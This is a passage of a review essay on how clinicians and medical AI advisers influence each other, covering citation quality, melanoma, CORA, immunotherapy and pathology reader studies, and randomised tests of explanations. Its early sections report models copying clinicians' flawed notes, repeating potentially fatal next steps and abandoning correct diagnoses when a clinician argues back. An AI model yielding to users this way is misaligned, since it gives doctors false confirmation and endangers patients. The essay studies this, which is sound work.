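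Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judgements by hand and mostly agreed with the judging model. *MedCite* (2025) notes that medical experts may disagree about how far a document supports a statement, so the percentages depend partly on how strict the judge is. The test was also easier than ordinary use because GPT-4o mini had generated the questions from the guidelines, which could therefore usually answer them. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit of web sources, SourceCheckup, in which half or more of the models' medical responses were not fully supported.

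Citations can improve in quality without becoming much more useful for checking an AI's claims. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same patient questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. A larger share of the sources were high quality in 2026, but the share that fully supported the text rose less, and that rise was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a fully supported claim can be incomplete, unsafe or out of date.

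### When the model repeats the clinician's diagnosis

A language model can also repeat a doctor's mistake if she tells it what she suspects before asking for a diagnosis, so its agreement is then weaker evidence that she is right.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some with several settings for how much the model reasons before answering, for a total of 21 versions. They gave each version every case in three forms: alone, with an expert's notes, and with flawed notes. The expert's notes listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps. The flawed notes left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the models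 to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The models copied from the notes anyway. The share of replies that matched the expert's list on at least three diagnoses rose from 66 per cent without the notes to 94 per cent with them. In a smaller test with lists that practising clinicians had written for six other cases, the share for GPT-4o rose from 8 to 79 per cent. Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree openly with its user. Copying is harder for a doctor to notice than open agreement, because the list of diagnoses looks independent even when some of them are her own.

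The right diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20 percentage points more often with the expert's notes, though some of that gain came from repeating them. With the flawed notes, it appeared 5 points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The models also repeated harmful next steps from the flawed notes. Of the steps clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26 per cent.

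The researchers then simulated an argument. After a model chose a diagnosis, a scripted clinician disagreed and gave reasons for another one. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and otherwise for a wrong diagnosis that had been hard to dismiss in the published case discussion.

| Model | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 100% |
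| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 45.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5, extra reasoning | 5.6–7.3% | 26.3–27.5% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 6.6% | 11.9% |

LLaMA and GPT-4o adopted almost any diagnosis the clinician argued for, so they would rarely have corrected a clinician who argued back. GPT-5 with extra reasoning kept most of its right answers, but also most of its wrong ones. I expect a tool meant to check a doctor's work to do less harm if it rarely changes its answer than if it changes it whenever the doctor disagrees, because a doctor who is right can still overrule it.

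When a model gives up a right answer in this way, the doctor gets a false confirmation instead of a disagreement that might have made her look again. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the doctor was wrong about 30, and the AI was right about 24 of those. If the AI switched to her answer for a third of the 24, both would be wrong about 14 patients instead of 6. Lopez and colleagues did not measure how doctors respond to the models' replies, so their results show that a model can confirm an error but not that a doctor would then keep it.

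In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 exam-style questions to examine what makes a wrong opinion influential. When the question came with a wrong answer from a medical student, Claude Sonnet 5 gave that answer 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 per cent when the same answer came from a specialist. The model would have got some of these questions wrong anyway.

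Giving a reason made much more difference than stating the clinician's rank, although the researchers tested this only on GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models. When they told it that it was wrong and named another answer without giving a reason, it abandoned 1.2 per cent of its correct answers. It abandoned 31.2 per cent when they added an invented but plausible rationale, and 38.7 per cent when they also attributed the rationale to a clinician with stated authority. GPT-4o had written these rationales itself, after the researchers told it that each wrong option was correct. But valid rationales helped it correct 93.5 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 19.6 per cent when it received the right answer without a reason.

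GPT-4o gave up its right answers far more often in the study by Lopez and colleagues (97 per cent) than in the one by Zhu and colleagues. Lopez and colleagues used harder cases and wrong diagnoses that experts had found difficult to rule out, whereas Zhu and colleagues used every wrong option on the exam. Reasons don't always make models more compliant. In the simulated arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the wrong diagnosis in 43 per cent of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 74 per cent without them. A single rate for how often models adopt a clinician's mistake would therefore be misleading.

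### Attempts to make models more independent

Extra reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to be swayed by wrong arguments, but it also made GPT-5 miss more corrections, as the table shows. Extra reasoning also reduced the harm from flawed notes for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but had no consistent effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

Lopez and colleagues had more success with changes to the instructions. They told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure, or did both. Flawed notes had reduced the share of GPT-5's lists that contained the right diagnosis from 75.5 to 65.1 per cent, and each of the three changes closed that gap. The models still benefited from good notes. A doctor who is confidently wrong wouldn't add the sentence herself, but software could add it automatically. However, the changes did not reliably stop GPT-5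 from repeating potentially fatal steps, and one made it repeat them more often.

Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 per cent. But it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps, and GPT-4o and LLaMA still repeated around 30 per cent of the potentially fatal ones.

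An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests how easily a model's resistance to clinicians' mistakes can change, though they did not test a dedicated remedy. When three physicians unanimously told Claude Sonnet 5 that its correct answer was wrong, it abandoned the answer in 39.8 per cent of cases. When the message added that current guidelines supported the original answer, the model never abandoned it. The model did not look up the guidelines, so a false statement might have worked as well. The researchers tried this only on questions the model had answered correctly, and the same sentence could make a wrong answer harder to correct.

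Lopez and colleagues recommend that if a model readily adopts the doctor's view, it should give its diagnosis before she enters hers. This is compatible with Kempt and Nagel's requirement that the doctor commit to a diagnosis first, as long as she records it where the model can't read it. Keeping it from the model is difficult if the model draws on the patient's record, which may already contain her working diagnosis.

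## Reader studies that record the doctor's answer before and after advice

In a reader study, doctors judge past cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. Suppose doctors working alone get 70 of 100 cases right, and doctors with AI advice get 80 right. The advice may have led doctors to correct 10 wrong answers and abandon no right ones, or to correct 25 and abandon 15. Both possibilities produce the same averages, so researchers need to record each answer before and after the advice to tell them apart and to sort every decision into one of the eight outcomes.

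Some researchers show the advice as soon as the doctor has answered, then let the doctor revise. Any change is probably a response to the advice, but a doctor who has just committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. Other researchers wait at least two weeks, then ask for a new diagnosis with the advice on the screen from the start. But doctors don't always give the same answer to the same image twice, so some of the changes are not caused by the AI.

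### Melanoma or mole

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) used the second method in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The 116 clinicians who finished the study were almost all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each diagnosed the same magnified photographs of 14 skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the same diagnosis with an explanation in the third. The researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same each time.

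The explanation named the features the AI had found, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined the relevant regions on the photograph. Dermatologists had labelled these features in the training images, and the AI diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma features. The explanation therefore used the doctors' vocabulary and named features that determined the diagnosis, but the AI was still wrong about one lesion in five.

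Average accuracy was 66.2 per cent without help, 72.3 per cent with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2 per cent with the explanation as well. Only the first gain was statistically significant.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler argued in their letter that averages like these hide important errors. Wies and colleagues replied by publishing the full counts for the 109 clinicians who took part in all three rounds, comparing their unaided diagnoses with those they made when they saw the explanations.

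| First diagnosis | AI | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong | Share wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 795 | 58 | 7% |
| Wrong | Right | 199 | 160 | 45% |
| Right | Wrong | 82 | 64 | 44% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 131 | 87% |
| All | | 1,095 | 413 | 27% |

When the clinician and the AI were both wrong, 131 of 150 diagnoses stayed wrong. These false confirmation errors made up about a third of all wrong final diagnoses. Missed corrections were more numerous. Clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis in 160 of the 359 cases where only the AI was right. When only the clinician was right, clinicians changed 64 of 146 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

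Clinicians changed their diagnosis in 52 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and in 8 per cent of the cases where it agreed. Whether the AI was right made much less difference, since clinicians who faced a disagreement switched 55 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 44 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right in 71 per cent of all disagreements and in 76 per cent of those where the clinician switched, so clinicians chose when to switch only slightly better than chance.

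In his bachelor's thesis in economics, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, Victor Rosenbacke (2026) finds the same pattern in 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. He also reports that clinicians at every skill level failed to reliably catch false confirmation. His three conditions match those of the melanoma study, so the thesis is probably a second analysis of the same data rather than independent support.

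These counts come from the round with explanations, so they must be compared with the round that showed only the AI's diagnosis to see what the explanations added. Before any advice, clinicians had already given the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 51 per cent of the cases it got wrong. Agreement with wrong advice averaged 63.0 per cent when they saw the AI's diagnosis and 67.9 per cent when they also saw the explanation. (The comparison is rough because the 51 per cent pools the decisions of 109 clinicians, while the other two figures are averages over 116.) Most of the rise in agreement therefore came with the diagnosis alone. The further rise of 4.8 percentage points with the explanation may be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11.

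Explanations may also have helped clinicians accept correct advice. In the 359 cases where only the AI was right, clinicians failed to adopt its diagnosis 170 times when they saw the diagnosis alone and 160 times when they also saw an explanation. Relative AI reliance therefore rose from 53 to 55 per cent. Wies and colleagues credit the explanations with preventing those ten errors. But every clinician saw the explanations last, after diagnosing the same lesion twice and seeing the same advice once, so repetition could easily account for the difference.

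Both changes are in the direction we would expect if explanations persuade clinicians to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Across all cases, agreement with the AI rose by 2.4 points, a small but statistically significant increase. The study doesn't show that the explanations misled anyone. They clearly raised clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, without a clear gain in accuracy.

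A wrong diagnosis in this study would not always have led to the wrong treatment. Clinicians could choose "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)" (a nevus is a mole), and Chanda and colleagues counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A doctor who mistook a melanoma for a mole but chose to excise it was counted as wrong, although the patient would have had the cancer removed.

### Whether the best doctors got worse

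The letter also claimed that the best clinicians lost accuracy. Wies and colleagues confirmed this using the letter's definition of the best clinicians, those who scored above the AI's 80.4 per cent in the first round. These 15 clinicians made 26 errors alone and 38 with the AI and its explanations. The weakest group was roughly the bottom fifth.

| Group, by first-round accuracy | Decisions | Errors alone | Errors with AI and explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with both |
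|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 15 | 205 | 26 | 38 | 87% | 81% |
| Middle 74 | 1,031 | 338 | 276 | 67% | 73% |
| Weakest 20 | 272 | 145 | 99 | 47% | 64% |

One explanation is that good doctors gave up correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the best group first gave 26 right answers, then changed 12 of them to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Its relative self-reliance, the share of those right answers it kept, was 54 per cent, no better than the 56 per cent for clinicians as a whole.

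But this way of choosing the groups would produce some decline even if the AI had no effect, because a score on 14 lesions depends partly on luck. If all 109 clinicians had been equally skilled, each with a 66 per cent chance of being right about any lesion, about 11 would still have scored above 80.4 per cent. In a later round, their average would have fallen back towards 66 per cent, an effect called regression to the mean. The same effect would raise the score of the weakest group, whose 47 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing when half the lesions are melanomas. Some of that group's improvement would probably have happened without any advice.

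There is a sign of this in the best group's counts. Its members changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. In 8 of those cases the AI was also right, so they can't have gone wrong by following its diagnosis, although a strange explanation might have made them doubt it. They also corrected 8 wrong answers, for a net increase of 12 errors. Without the 8 losses that the AI's diagnosis can't explain, the net increase would have been 4.

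It would be better to group clinicians by something other than their baseline score, such as years of experience or the number of lesions they see each week, both of which Wies and colleagues mention. In the original study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to take the photographs, gained slightly more when an explanation was added to the AI's diagnosis. The correlation was weak (0.2), and it covers only the effect of adding the explanation, so it doesn't settle whether AI advice makes experts worse. It would also help to split each clinician's first-round lesions into two halves, using one to pick the best clinicians and the other to measure how good they were.

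### A language model that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a team with the same lead author used the immediate method to study written answers with citations. The team built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. They tested it on 46 physicians from 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training.

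Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, most of them from medical exams. After choosing an answer, the physician saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. The researchers asked the physician to rate whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, regardless of whether the physician thought that answer was correct. The physician then kept or changed the first choice. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that a famous textbook wouldn't sway anyone.

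Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after advice, over 736 decisions. It improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for 8 and fell for 1. The paper gives the number of answers that physicians changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with separate counts for questions where only the physician's first answer or only the advice was right. The other outcomes can be calculated from these counts.

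| Physician's first answer | CORA | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Share wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 | 1% |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 | 36% |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 | 100% |
| All | | 608 | 128 | 17% |

Physicians were wrong at first in 215 decisions. CORA was right in 171 of these and wrong in the other 44. All 110 corrections came from the 171, so none of the 44 ended with the right answer. As in the melanoma study, physicians and the AI were wrong together more often than they would have been if their mistakes were unrelated, here about 1.6 times as often.

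The 44 cases are an upper limit on false confirmation errors in the strict sense, where CORA gave the physician's own wrong answer. The questions had several options, so the physician and CORA may have chosen different wrong ones. The paper doesn't count those cases separately.

In the melanoma study, by contrast, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 19 of the 150 cases in which the AI had matched their initial error. Ordinary inconsistency would produce some of these corrections, because the clinicians diagnosed each lesion afresh weeks later and, with only two possible diagnoses, any switch from a wrong one was a correction. The result therefore doesn't show that dermatologists are better at escaping false confirmation when they look at pictures. Inconsistency would also produce some of the 58 cases in which clinicians changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had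 agreed with them. Physicians using CORA, who revised their answers on the spot, made this kind of change in only 1 per cent of the cases in which they and the AI were both right, compared with 7 per cent in the melanoma study.

Chanda and colleagues caution that physicians may have improved just because they considered each question twice. This seems to account for only a small part of the gain, because if a second look were enough to correct many mistakes, physicians should have corrected at least a few of the 44 shared errors. But those questions may have been unusually hard, and CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged physicians from thinking again.

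The most striking result, on the citations, covers only the decisions where exactly one of CORA and the physician was right at first.

| Physician's rating of the citations | Only CORA was right: physician took its answer | Only the physician was right: physician kept the answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

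When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians' relative AI reliance was much higher and their relative self-reliance much lower. They gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when they saw support for a wrong one, but only 2 of 25 when they saw none. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few decisions. Relative self-reliance when physicians saw support was 34.8 per cent (8 of 23), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 53 per cent.

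The cause of the gap is also unclear. The abstract describes physicians' resistance to wrong answers as falling from 92 to 34.8 per cent, but these percentages come from different decisions, grouped by the physicians' own ratings of the citations. They gave those ratings after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final choice. A physician already inclined to switch might have read the cited passage generously, while one who was sure of the right answer would have had good reason to find it inadequate. To find out whether apparent support changes minds, researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random, which Chanda and colleagues recommend. No group of physicians saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study also can't show that citations made wrong answers harder to reject.

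The physicians' impressions of the citations did help somewhat to distinguish CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The paper's percentages imply that most of them saw support for about 85 per cent of the right answers, but also for 46 per cent of the wrong ones. By the rule in the theory section, apparent support should multiply the odds that CORA is right by about 1.9.

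The same counts make physicians' deference look more reasonable than the paper's title suggests. When a citation seemed supportive, CORA alone was right 121 times and the physician alone 23 times. A physician who switched was therefore choosing the answer more likely to be right, which is the standard Fok and Weld propose for appropriate reliance. Even when no citation seemed supportive, CORA alone was right 50 times and the physician alone 25 times, yet physicians switched to CORA's answer in only 17 of those 50 cases.

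Physicians stayed wrong despite correct advice 61 times and switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice 17 times. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have got 87.5 per cent of the questions right instead of 82.6. In this sample, they lost more right answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much. That balance would change with a less accurate system, and the comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in a clinic.

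CORA's citations were probably also better in this study than in ordinary use. The researchers chose only from questions for which the system had rated its search results sufficient, which made up fewer than half of their collection. They did not tell physicians in the invitation that some of CORA's answers or citations would be wrong, so participants may have been less suspicious than a doctor who has already seen such a system fail.

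### Predicting who will benefit from immunotherapy

The oncologists in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* had to predict the course of a disease, whereas the melanoma clinicians and CORA's users answered questions with known solutions. The oncologists read the records of 100 real patients with advanced lung cancer who had received immunotherapy, and predicted whether the treatment had at least temporarily stopped the cancer from growing. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten less specialised doctors each assessed ten patients, so each patient was assessed by one doctor from each group. Each doctor made a prediction first without the tool and then with it. The tool showed its own prediction with a chart of how much each finding, such as a raised blood marker or a tumour in the liver, had pushed that prediction up or down.

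The doctors' accuracy rose from 57 per cent before the advice to 65 per cent after it. They adopted correct advice 74.5 per cent of the time, but specialists followed wrong advice 72.2 per cent of the time and the other doctors 63.6 per cent. These figures are too weak to show that specialists are easier to mislead, and it would be surprising if they were. The study had only 200 assessments, and these percentages could come from as few as 18 decisions by specialists and 11 by the others.

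Much of the rise in accuracy may reflect greater optimism in a group of patients where optimism was usually right. Treatment had controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who predicted success for everyone would have been right 65 per cent of the time. Doctors correctly predicted 87 per cent of the successes with the tool, up from 72 per cent without it. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that they correctly predicted only about 20 of 70 failures before using the tool and about 17 afterwards. A wrong prediction of success could mean months of side effects without benefit for the patient.

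The tool also increased agreement between the specialist and the other doctor assessing the same patient, from 0.11 to 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study presents this as an improvement, and it may be one if the doctors were converging on the right answer. But both had read the same prediction and the same chart, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had judged independently.

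Every doctor who saw a prediction also saw its explanation, so the study can't separate the influence of the two.

### When the answer is a number

Many medical judgements are estimates, so a doctor can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied one such task, estimating the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Pathologists often make this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable if there are too few tumour cells. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation that would have affected treatment.

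Twenty-eight pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, made this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI marked each cell it had counted with a coloured dot. As an explanation, it also showed the cell it rated most likely to be a tumour cell and the one it rated least likely. The estimates were real AI output, and about half were very accurate.

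The researchers looked at cases where the final estimate was more than 5 percentage points from the truth, and where the participant's two estimates and the AI's were all too high or all too low. For every 10 points between the AI's estimate and the participant's first estimate, the final estimate was about 6 points from the AI's. This alone isn't evidence of bias, because a participant who always moved 40 per cent of the way to the AI's estimate would produce the same result.

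Rosbach and colleagues recognised this and ran a second analysis to estimate how much weight participants gave to the AI's figure and to their own first estimate. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of a wrong first estimate and erred in the same direction, participants gave it a weight of 0.60 and their own estimate 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI's figure was close to their own. The researchers conclude that people give more weight to advice that confirms their mistakes.

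The choice of cases may exaggerate this difference, though the conclusion is plausible. Suppose the true figure is 40 per cent, a pathologist first estimates 70, and the AI gives 42. If she moves to 42, her final answer is nearly right, so the analysis excludes it because it covers only wrong final answers. If she moves only to 65, her answer is included. The analysis therefore excludes some of the people who followed distant advice most closely, but it excludes nobody in this way from the group with close advice, because the AI was always wrong there. This would make distant advice seem less influential than it was.

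Participants made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown, with the image blurring after three-quarters of the time. When hurried, they relied more on the AI in general, and its influence depended less on how close its advice was to their first estimate. The researchers had expected time pressure to make participants favor advice that matched their first view even more. One possible explanation is that people in a hurry accept whatever figure is on the screen, which reduces confirmation bias but raises the risk of automation bias.

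### What would have happened without the AI

In all four studies, the count of false confirmation errors includes doctors who would have stayed wrong without the advice. The doctor in the opening example might have prescribed antibiotics even without the tool.

The size of this problem depends on how often doctors correct their own mistakes without advice. In the melanoma study, 131 of the 150 shared errors remained. If the clinicians would have repeated 80 per cent of these errors without help a few weeks later, 120 would have remained anyway, and the AI would account for 11. If they would have repeated only 60 per cent, the AI would account for 41. The study can't show which is closer to the truth, because the clinicians never had a second full round without advice. They only saw one image again within the first round, as a check on their consistency.

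The 45 per cent of wrong diagnoses that clinicians kept when the AI was right cannot replace that missing figure, because in those cases they had correct advice to help them change their answer. The lesions that the AI got wrong were probably also harder for people, so clinicians would have been less likely to correct themselves.

The most striking figure in this literature has the same problem. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used an AI to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. In the melanoma study they made up about a third, and in the CORA study at most a third. These shares measure the errors that a doctor's review failed to catch, which matters to anyone relying on that review as a safeguard, but they don't measure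 how many errors the AI's agreement caused.

An error is easier to attribute to wrong advice when the doctor's first answer was right. Physicians using CORA changed 17 of 48 correct first answers to wrong ones when its advice was wrong, and 6 of 473 when its advice was right. Harder questions might explain some of that gap, but the advice probably explains most of it.

To measure the harm from false confirmation, researchers could ask all the doctors for a first answer, then choose at random who sees the AI's advice with its explanation and who looks at the case again without it. Among doctors whose first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, the difference between the two groups in the share who stayed wrong would be the effect of the AI's agreement. A third group would need to see the advice without the explanation so that researchers could tell whether the explanation added to the harm.

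## Randomised experiments: practising clinicians given wrong advice with and without a reason

Several teams have tested whether a reason makes wrong advice harder to reject by giving comparable groups of practising clinicians the same wrong advice and showing only some groups a reason for it. Most of these teams did not ask clinicians for their own answer before showing them the advice, so the results can't be used to count false confirmation errors.

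### Three results that are easy to confuse

Suppose doctors get 70 per cent of cases right on their own, and 55 per cent when an AI gives them wrong advice without an explanation. Another group receives the same wrong advice with an explanation. If that group scores 48 per cent, the explanation has made the wrong advice more harmful. If it scores 55 per cent, the explanation has not reduced the harm, and if it scores 64 per cent, the explanation has reduced it.

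All three scores are below 70 per cent, so a researcher who compared the second group only with doctors working alone would find a loss of accuracy every time, even when the explanation had helped. The effect of the explanation is the difference from 55 per cent. Published summaries often give the comparison with doctors working alone, and readers then take a failure to reduce harm as proof that explanations cause it. A hospital has a reason to remove explanations if they make errors worse, but if they only fail to help, it has a reason not to rely on them as a safeguard.

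Experiments also need to compare right advice with and without an explanation. Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6 points when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy then rises by 1.2 points if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but falls by 1.5 points if it is right half the time.

Reviewers usually count averages of this sort. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. A study in which explanations made wrong advice more persuasive could belong to any of the three groups, depending on how often its AI was right.

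### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug.

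Each clinician made five choices without AI and twelve with a simulated recommendation. Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong. A wrong recommendation put a poor drug at the top of a list of five and left the other four, all reasonable, in place. Clinicians saw the recommendations with one of three explanations or with none. The first was an uninformative sentence stating that the recommendations used the patient's diagnosis codes. The second listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The third gave prescribing rules that linked the patient's history to the drugs, such as a preference for sedating drugs in patients who can't sleep.

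| Explanation | Score with right advice (95% interval) | Score with wrong advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355–0.433) | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Empty sentence | 0.357 (0.318–0.397) | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| Four features | 0.397 (0.356–0.437) | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 (0.352–0.428) | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |

Clinicians scored 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381) without any AI. In the paper's best-known result, wrong advice with a list of features lowered this to 0.262, a statistically significant fall. But wrong advice with no explanation also lowered it, to 0.298, so the list accounts for at most the remaining 0.036. Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between the two kinds of wrong advice. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of the list runs from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of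 0.03.

Clinicians scored significantly worse than with no AI when wrong advice came with a list of features, but not when it came alone. The two scores are close together, and each rests on a single answer per clinician, so a small difference was enough to put them on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations did not solve the problem of wrong recommendations, and their data support this. They add that explanations can make overreliance worse, which may be true of lists of features, but this experiment doesn't establish it. When the explanation was prescribing rules, the score was 0.029 better than with wrong advice alone, though that difference is just as uncertain.

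Clinicians also made little use of correct advice. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation, but with the AI's help they scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without it. The patients who would have lost most in this experiment were those whose doctors ignored a good recommendation. None of the explanations made clinicians noticeably more willing to accept the right drug. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those not familiar with it at all. The extremely familiar group also scored lower on average.

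All these figures warrant caution because Jacobs and colleagues recruited the clinicians over two days, partly through social media, and treated the specialists' opinion as the truth. The low scores without AI suggest that ordinary prescribers and the specialists had rather different views about which drug was best.

### Doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites the antidepressant experiment for the narrower finding that explanations did not protect clinicians from poor advice. Its own experiment tested whether an explanation makes doctors follow an AI more closely.

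Eighty-six intensive care doctors reviewed records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses that earlier doctors had given to similar patients, the dose suggested by a system called the AI Clinician, or that suggestion with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each.

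The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, compared with what doctors prescribed from the record alone. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount with or without an explanation. The suggestion clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. Nagendran and colleagues give no interval for the difference between the two fluid shifts, but the shifts varied so much (their standard deviations were 83 and 60 millilitres) that the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

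The explanation may have given doctors little reason to accept the recommended dose. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one dose per group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group. That explains why the system put the patient in that group, but not why the dose suits such patients. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

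Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the researchers planted no errors and could not judge any prescription right or wrong. The experiment can't show whether the explanation made bad advice more or less harmful. If the explanation led doctors to follow good suggestions more closely and bad ones less closely, the average shift could have stayed the same.

### Heat maps that exposed the flaw

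A better way to test the safeguard is with an AI that gives wrong advice for a visibly bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used such an AI. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage that narrows the airways) each were to be a cause. The doctor in the opening example faced much the same alternatives.

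Participants first judged two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The heat maps showed the models' bias. Michael Sjoding, a member of the team, told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that one model was biased towards finding heart failure in overweight patients and that its explanation highlighted body fat. Another relied on low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Neither body fat nor low bone density is a sensible reason for the diagnosis, so a clinician who understood the heat map had grounds to reject the prediction.

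Accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map | Effect of the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.3 |

(The last figure differs from the others by a tenth because of rounding.) Clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps did slightly better than those who saw only its predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. This rules out a large harm from the heat maps, but they may have done nothing or recovered more than half of the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions. Jabbour and colleagues showed that clinicians given the heat maps still did 9.1 points worse than they had on their own.

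This result counts against the argument that a faithful explanation protects patients by exposing bad reasons, possibly because the clinicians did not know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 per cent of them were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. To such a reader, colour over the soft tissue at the side of the chest may look like imprecise drawing instead of a warning. The reader also has to infer that the model has used the patient's weight, because a heat map can't show this directly. Jabbour and colleagues thought that descriptions in words might work better.

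### A correct explanation of a wrong diagnosis

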